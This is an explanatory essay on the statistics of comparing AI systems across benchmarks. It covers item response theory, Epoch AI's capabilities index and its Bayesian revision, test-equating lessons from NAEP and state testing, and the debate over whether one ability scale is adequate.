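The old system is 1 unit above the difficulty of X, and the middle one is 2 units above it. The middle system is also 1 unit below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 3 units harder than X. The new system is level with Y, which puts it 2 units above the old one. This comparison depends on the middle system having the same capability on both benchmarks.

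With real data the slopes are also unknown, so one middle system is not enough. Ho and colleagues left out any system with results on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure plenty of overlap. They then estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes.

Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. That left 253 free values, with about five scores for each value. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high reasoning setting, was 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

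### How well the formula fits

The formula assumes that one number captures what an AI system can do, which Ho and colleagues say "is of course not the case". They used one number anyway because few people had tried to combine benchmarks like this, and they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

The model fit the data fairly well. Its predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also noted that the rankings broadly match users' experience, for example in placing GPT-5 above the earlier o3. That is weak support, since almost any sensible average of benchmark scores would do the same.

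Some of the prediction errors were systematic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini systems tended to do better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. In Lord's terms this is misfit, so a system's estimated capability will depend somewhat on whether it was tested on more coding benchmarks or more visual ones.

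A good fit supports some comparisons better than others. Much of the variation in these scores comes from the difference between weak and strong systems, which is easy to predict. The ten strongest systems in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gap of 0.2 changes the expected score by at most 5 points, half the typical prediction error. The formula can therefore predict several years of progress well and still rank two competing systems from the same month in the wrong order.

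Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the S-shaped curve. It fitted about equally well, so fit was not enough to determine the shape of the curve either.

### The empty four fifths

Adaptive tests also leave most of the grid empty, but this does no harm because the computer chooses the next item based on answers already in the data.

AI developers may instead choose which results to publish based on the scores. If a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the best six, the other four scores are missing because they were lower, and the estimate of the system's capability will be too high. Epoch AI accepts that developers' reports might be cherry-picked. It reduces the problem by running its own evaluations and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. Epoch AI's own priorities also make coverage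 uneven. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the group explained that it tends to give priority to leading systems, so data on smaller ones are patchier.

### What averaging over items loses

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. This let them cover a much wider range of benchmarks than earlier applications of item response theory to AI did, but it also had drawbacks.

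One drawback is that a benchmark's slope mixes the discrimination of its items with the spread of their difficulties. On a benchmark of one-parameter items, half with difficulty −3 and half with difficulty 3, a system with ability 1 would score 55% and a system with ability 3 would score 75%. If all the items had difficulty 0, the same systems would score 73% and 95%. Every item in both benchmarks has a discrimination of 1, but the first benchmark looks far less discriminating because its items' difficulties are spread out. No single slope describes the first benchmark either, because the weaker system's score implies a slope of 0.20 and the stronger system's implies 0.36.

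Weighting is another problem. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would about double its weight in the fit, although the answers would be the same. By the same logic, an average over the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, counts as one data point, and so does an average over a few dozen questions. Calibrating individual items would avoid this problem, provided local independence held.

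Averages also hide the faults that item-level checks are designed to find. A wrong answer key or a question that leaked into training data only slightly raises or lowers the benchmark's score. Ho and colleagues consider a question-level version of their method a promising next step.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few systems do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

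A small calculation suggests why the error goes upwards. Suppose a system with capability 2.5 scores 3% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The formula puts the difficulty at 4.24. A guess of 5.24 would predict a score of 0.4%, a miss of less than 3 points, while a guess of 3.24 would predict 19%, a miss of almost 16 points. Because the fit squares the misses, it penalises the low guess about 36 times as heavily as the high one. Scores near zero can therefore show that a benchmark isn't easy, but they give very little information about how hard it is.

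Better systems eventually reach the steep part of the curve, and the estimate improves. Since Epoch AI fits all its data together, this correction may also slightly shift a system's estimated capability, even if nobody has tested that system again.

### The Bayesian index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The news site ProPakistani reported that the index ranked 198 systems when Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 161.

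In November 2026, Epoch AI kept the formula but changed how it estimates the values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the reasons were better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare systems directly. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps. The formula gives an expected score μ for each system on each benchmark. The actual score then follows a beta distribution around μ, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 1, as percentages must. Its spread is

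standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is a noise level that Epoch AI estimates separately for each benchmark. If s is 0.1, actual scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90%, and by 2 points around 99%.

A noise level of 0.1 is large, equal to the scatter that chance alone would produce on a test of 25 independent, equally hard questions. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, little of the noise can come from the choice of questions. Most of it must reflect differences in setup, or strengths and weaknesses that one number doesn't capture. The method treats these deviations as independent across benchmarks, but a system that is especially good at coding will score higher than predicted on every coding benchmark. This is the local independence problem between benchmarks instead of items, and it makes the stated uncertainty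 too small.

A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of limit affects the capability estimate. On a benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21 (in ECI points), a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 178, while 99% corresponds to 167. The full method allows for noise and uses several benchmarks per system, so the effect on a published score should be smaller. Tim H (2026) raised the issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the change.

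The rule for including a system is now stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI's normalisation. A system that qualifies keeps its other scores too. The rule makes sense because a score's information about capability shrinks with μ(1 − μ). Compared with a score at 50%, a score at 10% or 90% is still about 36% as informative, but a score at 99% is only about 4% as informative.

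The prior distributions for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide, so they barely pull estimates towards the average. To fix the zero and the unit, Epoch AI sets two systems by definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other system's place follows from

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The two anchor systems therefore have no uncertainty in their scores, and any error in the estimated distance between them affects the scores of all the other systems. If the true distance were 5% larger than estimated, a system at 174 would drop by about 2 points.

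The computer normally produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible values. A system's published ECI is the average of its capability values across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. Given the data, the priors and the formula, there is a 90% probability that the system's capability lies in that interval.

An analyst can compare two systems by counting the sets in which one is ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the assumption that a single scale is adequate. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate scores for math and software engineering, and Fable 5.1 led Astra on software engineering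 by 167 to 164. The 99% probability is therefore not a good reason to choose Astra for programming.

### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
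| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose one system has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Both scores correspond to an ECI of 150, so the 13-point difference between them doesn't indicate a difference in ability. A system that scored 59% on ARC-AGI would have an ECI of about 147.

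The Rasch school would object to this pair because ARC-AGI is the harder benchmark at abilities below 145.4 and the easier one above. Epoch AI can accept this because its formula predicts the reversal and corrects for it. But the correction depends on how accurately the slopes are estimated, whereas a Rasch model doesn't estimate slopes.

A benchmark with a steeper slope also measures capability more precisely, but over a narrower range. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If scores on both scatter by 10 percentage points, a single WeirdML result gives a system's ECI to within about 5 points, and a single ARC-AGI result to within about 2. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the same three quantities (slope, difficulty and noise) to calculate how precisely a benchmark measures capability at each level.

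### The leading scores

Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the current ECI record of 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which Lee had earlier scored at 166. The change of method probably explains only part of that 3-point rise, since it moved the scores of systems stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six systems, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An ECI score compares a system with other systems and doesn't show that it is qualified for any job.

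At these levels, ARC-AGI barely separates systems, because the formula predicts 99.8% for a system at 174 and 99.3% for one at 169. On WeirdML it predicts 91% and 87%, a difference well within the usual scatter. The order of the leading systems therefore depends mostly on harder benchmarks, which are the newest, so Epoch AI has had the least data to estimate their difficulties.

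## Comparison only through a tested link between tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' formula to link benchmarks and compare systems that have no benchmark in common. Psychometricians who specialise in equating would want more evidence before relying on such a comparison. Equating is the strictest form of linking and allows a score on one test to replace a score on another. These specialists point out that an analyst can compute a conversion between any two tests, whatever they measure. The meaning of the converted score depends on how the tests were built and what data connect them.

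Suppose a group of systems averages 60 on benchmark A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 on benchmark B, with a standard deviation of 20. Linear equating matches the means and standard deviations, so a score of 70 on A becomes 60 on B. Equipercentile equating matches percentiles, so the group's 90th-percentile score on A becomes its 90th-percentile score on B. Both methods would produce a conversion even if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, such as chess and Latin.

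The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of a study for the US Congress, contrasts linking tests with converting temperatures. A temperature of 35 degrees Celsius always equals 95 degrees Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same quantity, whereas two reading tests may cover different skills. The study's summary gives the extreme case of a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, which anyone could calculate but nobody could interpret.

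### Five requirements

Specialists usually require five things before they call a link equating:

- Both tests measure the same ability.
- They are equally reliable, meaning that their measurement errors are about the same size at equivalent scores.
- The conversion is symmetric, so converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score.
- The conversion is equitable, so no test-taker has a reason to prefer one test to the other.
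- The conversion comes out the same in every population.

Regression, the usual way to predict one score from another, does not meet the symmetry requirement. When Virginia replaced its school tests in 1997, eighth-grade mathematics scores on the old and new tests correlated at 0.81. At that correlation, regression predicts that a pupil 2 standard deviations above average on the old test will be 1.62 above average on the new one. Predicting back from 1.62 gives 1.31 on the old test instead of the original 2.

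The Research Council repeats the testing lore that candidates who expect to fail should take the less reliable form of a test if they can choose, because it gives them a better chance of a score they don't deserve.

More data can't fix a link that differs between populations. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* distinguishes a link's accuracy, which improves with more test-takers, from its consistency across groups, which depends on the tests and on what the test-takers have been taught. If one state teaches the content of test A and another does not, a link built in the first state will be wrong by about the same amount for every pupil in the second. AI developers also train their systems on different material, so a link built using one developer's systems may be wrong for another's.

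Differences in ability alone do not seem to cause this problem. Skaggs and Lissitz (1988), in *Effect of examinee ability on test equating invariance*, simulated pairs of tests and linked them using the Rasch model, the three-parameter model and equipercentile equating. All three methods gave reasonably stable links whether the simulated examinees had low, medium or high ability. Studies of real tests had produced conflicting results, so Skaggs and Lissitz suspected that real tests measure more than one ability.

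### Lord's argument about equity

Equity requires that, at every ability, the converted scores from one form have the same distribution as scores on the other. Equal average scores are not enough, because a candidate may care about the chance of reaching a pass mark. Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that two forms with any measurement error can meet this condition only if they match item for item, in which case they need no conversion.

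In an example of this problem under the one-parameter model, Form A has 100 items of difficulty 0, and Form B has 50 items of difficulty −2 and 50 of difficulty 2. The analyst converts each score on A to the expected score on B for a system of the same ability.

| | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on A | 50 | 88 |
| Expected score on B | 50 | 74 |
| Standard deviation of A scores after conversion to B | 2.1 | 4.1 |
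| Standard deviation of B scores | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Conversion matches the average scores on the two tests but not their scatter. Suppose the pass mark is 55 on B, equivalent to 61.5 on A. A system of ability 0 will pass about 8% of the time if it takes B and 1% of the time if it takes A.

In this model, the variance of scores at a given ability equals the form's information, I. The expected score also rises with ability at the rate I. Near that ability, converting from A to B therefore multiplies differences between scores by I_B / I_A, which gives the converted scores a standard deviation of about

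√I_A × I_B / I_A = I_B / √I_A

Real B scores have a standard deviation of √I_B. The two standard deviations are equal only where I_A equals I_B, and they are equal at every ability only if the forms have the same number of items at each difficulty.

Testing organisations meet Lord's condition only approximately. The makers of the main American admissions tests write every form to the same blueprint, so converting scores between forms requires only small corrections. Two AI benchmarks by different authors, released three years apart, are much further from meeting the condition.

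### Weaker links and what they permit

Robert Mislevy (1992) and Robert Linn (1993) sorted links into grades so that users would not treat all of them as equating. The Research Council describes four grades.

| Grade | What the tests share | What the link permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Blueprint, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | The same general framework, but different length or difficulty | Reporting results on one scale, with different margins of error |
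| Projection | A group of people who took both | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction |
| Moderation | Neither specifications nor comparable test-takers | Very general comparisons |

Moderation comes in two kinds. Statistical moderation matches the distributions of scores, while social moderation relies on judges to decide which performances are equivalent.

Linking tests through item response theory, with its banks of calibrated items, counts as calibration. The Research Council's conditions for using it are that the items all assess the same material and that a large, representative group has answered them. A bank of arithmetic questions might meet these conditions, but a collection of coding, physics and office-work benchmarks probably doesn't. A link between those benchmarks may only be a projection, even if it uses the equations of calibration.

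Projection also narrows the range of scores. With a correlation of 0.81, the predicted scores have 81% of the standard deviation of the real ones. The best systems will therefore look less exceptional in a table that mixes predicted and measured scores.

### Collecting the data for a link

In the simplest design, one group takes both tests. People get tired, and the first test may give away answers to the second. AI systems avoid both problems if each question starts a fresh session. The AI version of this design is the common-system design, in which the systems that took both benchmarks connect them.

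Another design randomly splits a large group in half and gives each half a different test. The halves should be equal in ability, so any difference in average score reflects a difference between the tests. This design suits a school system with 100,000 pupils better than a few dozen leading AI systems.

The third design uses common items. One group takes form X, another takes form Y, and both forms contain the same anchor items. The anchors must cover the same content as the rest of the test. Different AI benchmarks rarely share items, but successive versions of one benchmark often do.

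Here is a common-item link with three anchors under the one-parameter model, where only the zero of the scale is unknown.

| Anchor | Difficulty on form X | Difficulty on form Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The anchors are the same questions on both forms, so their difficulties should differ only because the two calibrations have different zero points. The analyst subtracts 0.8 from every value on the Y scale, so a system with an ability of 1.5 on Y has an ability of 0.7 on X.

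Now suppose the third anchor became harder by 0.6 before the second group took it, perhaps because a formatting change confused the systems. Its difficulty on Y is then 2.1, the average on Y rises to 1.1, and the analyst subtracts 1.0, so the same system gets 0.5 on X. If the anchor had instead leaked into training data and become easier by 0.6, the system would get 0.9.

The error is the same for every system that took form Y, so testing a thousand more of them would leave it at 0.2. Using more anchors would reduce it. With 30, one item's drift of 0.6 moves the link by only 0.02. An analyst can also use the median of the separate differences, which are now 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4. The median is right here, but like the screening of benchmark items, this method assumes that most of the items are sound. Anchors may also behave differently for different groups of systems.

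### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, found in 1986 that reading had got much worse since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly better among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes, but not changes in the assessment itself. They could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

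Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that a panel of 15 experts blamed the changes. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions. The panel thought this might have hurt weaker readers most, since the gap between low and high scores had widened. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

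To find out, NAEP's staff gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988, which Education Week (1988) described as a "bridge" technique. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that average proficiency had fallen only slightly in 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from changes to the test booklets, which put the old questions in a new context. According to the Research Council's account, the investigators also found many very small effects, none of which could have caused the drop alone.

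A new booklet that makes all the old questions slightly harder is a more difficult problem than one drifting anchor. The anchors all shift together, so taking the median doesn't remove the shift. The 1988 bridge could detect it because pupils from the same year took both versions.

The bridge did not explain everything, and officials still kept the 1986 results out of the trend. The 1990 report offered the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

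### Linking state tests in 1999

President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in 1997. Some opponents suggested linking the tests that states already used, and Congress asked the Research Council whether this was possible. Its committee concluded in 1999 that it was not feasible to put the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' results on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests would help little unless they were very similar. Two particular tests might be linkable under limited conditions, but a link that served one purpose could mislead if used for another.

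The committee considered some successful links, including the Anchor Test Study, which connected eight reading tests in the early 1970s using 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils each. The scores were reasonably comparable, but the relationships between the tests differed by racial group, and publishers had changed the tests by the time the study came out.

Links usually predicted averages better than individual scores. In North Carolina, a link based on 2,824 pupils predicted the state's average NAEP score with modest error, but analysts had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four states, the 95% interval for one pupil's linked score was almost 2 standard deviations wide. An evaluator ranking two AI systems faces the same difficulty as with individual pupils, because each system is an individual case.

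Even a precise link could be wrong if people try harder on one test than on the other. One study linked a military entrance test to NAEP, and checks on the link showed differences of only about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that their NAEP answers did not count, so they may not have tried as hard on that test.

Links also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, apparently because teachers adapted their lessons to the state tests. A conversion table from the first year would overestimate later pupils' NAEP scores. Similarly, if AI developers train new systems on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark, a link based on earlier systems could overestimate the new systems' scores on other benchmarks.

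### Gaps in the AI record

To compare AI systems across benchmarks, an analyst needs a connected grid of results, in which shared systems or benchmarks link all the groups. Suppose systems 1 to 3 took benchmarks A and B, while systems 4 to 6 took C and D. Each group's scale then has its own arbitrary zero, so the data can't show which group is better. One system that took both B and C would connect them. But if that system were 0.5 better at C than its general ability implies, C would look 0.5 too easy, and systems 4 to 6 would all be estimated 0.5 too low.

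The gaps in the grid would do less harm if they were random. California once considered letting each school district choose from a list of linked tests. High scores could earn schools money, so many people feared that districts would pick the test that best matched their curriculum, and the state dropped the plan. AI developers have even more freedom, since they can run a benchmark before deciding whether to publish the result.

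As a rough calculation, suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and the scores scatter independently around the values predicted by the system's ability, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is close to the typical prediction error in the data of Ho and colleagues. If the developer publishes only the six scores that are highest relative to their predicted values, they will average about 6 points more than predicted. The top three would average about 11 points more.

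The measurement model attributes part of this excess to the system and part to the benchmarks, so the benchmarks look easier than they are. Other systems tested on those benchmarks then get lower estimates, even if an independent evaluator ran them on every benchmark. Collecting more published results doesn't remove the bias if developers select them the same way.

A developer may instead choose benchmarks before seeing any results, for example by testing a programming assistant only on programming. This doesn't hide bad results, but it still inflates the ability estimate of a system that is unusually good at programming.

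Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, had to link 4,605 scores of this mixed kind, from Epoch AI, other third parties, developers and unattributed sources, to measure how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality. Excluding benchmarks flagged for possible contamination barely changed the ranking of systems, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it moved the estimated price change by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift given that the headline estimate was a fall of 0.73. A link can evidently be good enough to rank systems but too fragile for a calculation that uses the distances between them.

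### An index that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, avoids selective reporting by running the evaluations itself. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the index. Systems that have taken the same version can be compared without a link between tests.

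Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63. In October, the later Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. The lower score is not evidence of a decline, because version 5 had different and mostly harder content. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then removed the science benchmark GPQA Diamond because the best systems were already close to its maximum score.

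The new version also changed the distances between systems. Some of the changes involve effort settings, which control how much computation a system uses for a task.

| Difference in index points | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader minus best open-weight system | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum minus low effort | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum minus low effort | 10 | 20 |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight system, although those of the best one here, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. It trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and by 25 on the new Terminal-Bench-Science. Those two benchmarks, weighted at 10% and 15%, account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index.

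Adding a constant to the old scores would not reproduce the new ones. A linear conversion would also fit poorly, because it would have to double one system's range but stretch the other's by only 45%. A curved conversion might fit both if the two ranges lie on different parts of the scale, but an analyst would need many systems scored on both versions to check this.

Benchmarks can change while keeping nearly the same name. The index now uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 and leaves out the 30 that seven leading systems had solved in all five attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score about 78% on all 70.

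Artificial Analysis compared the old and new versions of AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was 0.6. A few systems must therefore have lost much more than the rest, so subtracting the same amount from every old score would not give accurate new scores for them.

Many smaller changes resemble those at NAEP. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. In that period the company replaced the AI models that grade answers, and it raised one coding test's time limit from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been failing. These changes probably made the scores more accurate, but they also mean that scores from different months can differ for reasons unrelated to the systems.

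One component, AA-Briefcase, has an explicit anchor. It rates systems by pairwise comparisons of their work, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. The company freezes a system's rating for the index when it adds the system. In September it replaced the judges but kept the anchor. If the new judges prefer the style of newer systems to that of GPT-5.5, the newer systems' ratings will rise while GPT-5.5 stays at 1000 by definition.

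Users of the index have handled the break in different ways. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5 separately and gives no version 5 score to systems that lack one. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index because version 5 covered only the newest systems, and switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

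Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, but gives no anchors or linking method. An outsider would need to know which systems or benchmarks connect 2024 to late 2026 to judge whether the index can compare systems from those two periods. It would also help to know whether the link is the same for open-weight systems as for other systems, because open-weight systems fell much further behind when the tests changed.

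NAEP similarly has a long-term trend assessment that measures change and a main assessment whose content is updated to reflect educational priorities. The assessments use different scales. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the two trend lines do not quite match for the years both cover.

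## Ability as a profile that one scale cannot order

Equating specialists ask whether two tests measure the same ability. Some critics doubt that even one mathematics test, or one collection of AI benchmarks, measures a single ability. If systems have several skills that vary separately, a single scale hides some of the differences between them, and changing the items can reverse the systems' ranking.

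### Goldstein's objection

In the 1970s, British officials proposed that a government body, the Assessment of Performance Unit, use a Rasch item bank to track school standards over time. Goldstein (1979) opposed the plan in *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment*. The Rasch model requires items to have the same order of difficulty for every child. But schools teach different topics in different orders, often on purpose, so Goldstein thought a fair set of items was unlikely to meet that condition. Good fit would not have reassured him, because his colleague Bob Wood had shown that purely random events can fit the Rasch model very well.

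He also saw a contradiction in the item bank. Suppose one item suits the lessons of 1975 and another suits those of 1980. Their relative difficulty will change between those years, so under the Rasch model they can't share a scale. Yet a main reason for having a bank was to replace dated items.

T. G. K. Bryce defended the Rasch model with data from two 40-item Scottish physics exams, taken by 710 pupils in all. By his criterion, 38 items fitted the model in one year and 37 in the other. Goldstein and Blinkhorn (1982) replied in *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit* that the criterion was too weak. On other data sets, a more sensitive criterion had raised the average share of misfitting items from 16% to 69%.

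Their main argument concerned a test that mixes algebra and geometry, taken by pupils who differ in both. Any single score gives each subject some weight. An examiner can double the weight of algebra by giving two marks for each algebra item, or by including twice as many algebra items at one mark each. Different weights will generally rank the pupils differently. A Rasch ability estimate ranks pupils in the same order as the raw score, so its ranking depends on weights that the test maker may have chosen without noticing.

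Goldstein wanted test makers to choose the weights openly, on educational grounds. He compared a test to the Retail Price Index, which combines many separate prices. People may dispute its weights and still find it useful. He accepted that this approach meant giving up absolute comparisons over time, but an analyst could still compare regional differences in 1950 with those in 1980, using a test suited to each year.

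### Replies from the Rasch school

In *Historic Misunderstandings of the Rasch Model*, Linacre (2000) replied that the staff of a well-run item bank continually review it and drop obsolete items. He added that disagreement about what counts as mathematics is a problem for every testing method. He also pointed to the British Ability Scales, which were built with Rasch methods. Even a textbook critical of the Rasch model had described the scales as robust in clinical assessments of children.

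The point about mathematics is fair, but it supports Goldstein's view that someone has to choose the weights. Replacing obsolete items can also change those weights. If the new items demand more algebra than the old ones, the scale gives algebra more weight.

No real test is strictly unidimensional, so the analyst should ask whether the extra dimensions matter for the intended use of the scores. Linacre (2010), in *More Objections to the Rasch Model*, gives the example of reading and arithmetic scores that correlate at 0.8. A teacher planning lessons should treat them as two dimensions, while a school deciding whether a child moves up a grade can treat them as parts of one "educational achievement".

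Even with that correlation, if both skills follow bell curves, about one pair of children in five will rank one way on reading and the other way on arithmetic. This may be tolerable for decisions about moving up a grade, but an evaluator comparing two particular AI systems may have picked a pair whose order also depends on the skill tested.

Rasch analysts also rely on fit statistics to detect mixtures, although some mixtures fit perfectly. Linacre, in *Rasch Measures and Unidimensionality*, imagines analysing 500 careful children together with 500 who guess at random. The result is a scale of "arithmetic + random guessing", and its poor fit reveals the mixture. The dispute was still going 36 years after Goldstein's article, when Payanides, Robinson and Tymms (2015), in *Rasch measurement*, published another response to him.

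### A model with several skills

The multidimensional model replaces the single ability with a list of skills:

P = σ(a·θ − d)

θ is the system's list of skill levels, a is the item's list of weights on those skills, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in the earlier models. With two skills, a·θ means a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. Changing d raises or lowers the item's difficulty. With one skill and d = ab, the model reduces to the two-parameter model.

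Suppose the skills are coding and writing. A coding-heavy set of items has weights (0.8, 0.2), and a writing-heavy set has weights (0.2, 0.8). Four systems take both sets, and every item has d = 1. The table shows each system's a·θ, with its expected score in brackets.

| System | Coding, writing | Coding-heavy set | Writing-heavy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 2, 0 | 1.6 (65%) | 0.4 (35%) |
| Writer | 0, 2 | 0.4 (35%) | 1.6 (65%) |
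| Strong all-rounder | 2, 1 | 1.8 (69%) | 1.2 (55%) |
| Weak all-rounder | 1, 0.5 | 0.9 (48%) | 0.6 (40%) |

The coder scores 30 points higher than the writer on one set and 30 points lower on the other, even though neither system has changed and neither set contains a bad item.

Fit statistics computed within either set would not reveal the problem. All the coding-heavy items use the same weights, so one number, 0.8 × coding + 0.2 × writing, determines a system's chances on all of them. Those items fit the Rasch model exactly, even if their values of d differ. The writing-heavy items also fit exactly, but with a different number, so invariance holds within each set but not between them.

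Linking the sets through a common system doesn't help, because the choice of common system determines which specialist ranks higher. Suppose the coder took only the coding-heavy set, the writer took only the writing-heavy one, and each got 1.6. The strong all-rounder took both and got 1.8 on the coding-heavy set and 1.2 on the writing-heavy one. An analyst who assumes that the all-rounder has a single ability will add 0.6 to every result on the writing-heavy scale, which puts the writer at 2.2, ahead of the coder at 1.6. If the common system had instead been one with skills (1, 2), the analyst would have subtracted 0.6, and the writer would have been behind at 1.0.

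GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 swap places in this way between Epoch AI's general index and its software engineering score.

### What a one-dimensional fit measures

The items in most collections draw on different mixtures of skills. If an analyst fits a one-dimensional model anyway, the estimated ability is a weighted combination of those skills, which psychometricians call the reference composite. Ming-Mei Wang worked out its weights in the 1980s. If the skills are uncorrelated and equally spread among the test-takers, the composite's weights are the leading eigenvector of AᵀA, where A is the matrix of the items' skill weights, with one row per item. This eigenvector is the direction in which the items jointly discriminate best.

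For a test with 60 coding-heavy items and 40 writing-heavy ones, the composite is about 59% coding and 41% writing, so the coder ranks above the writer. If the test maker then adds 60 more writing-heavy items, the composite becomes about 39% coding and 61% writing, and the writer ranks above the coder. The longer test measures a different mix of abilities, so its score is not a more precise estimate of what the shorter test measured.

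The mix of abilities a scale measures can also change from its low end to its high end. If a benchmark's easy questions mostly need recall and its hard ones mostly need reasoning, score differences mostly reflect recall among weak systems and reasoning among strong ones. A system that moves from the bottom of the scale to the top has improved at both recall and reasoning.

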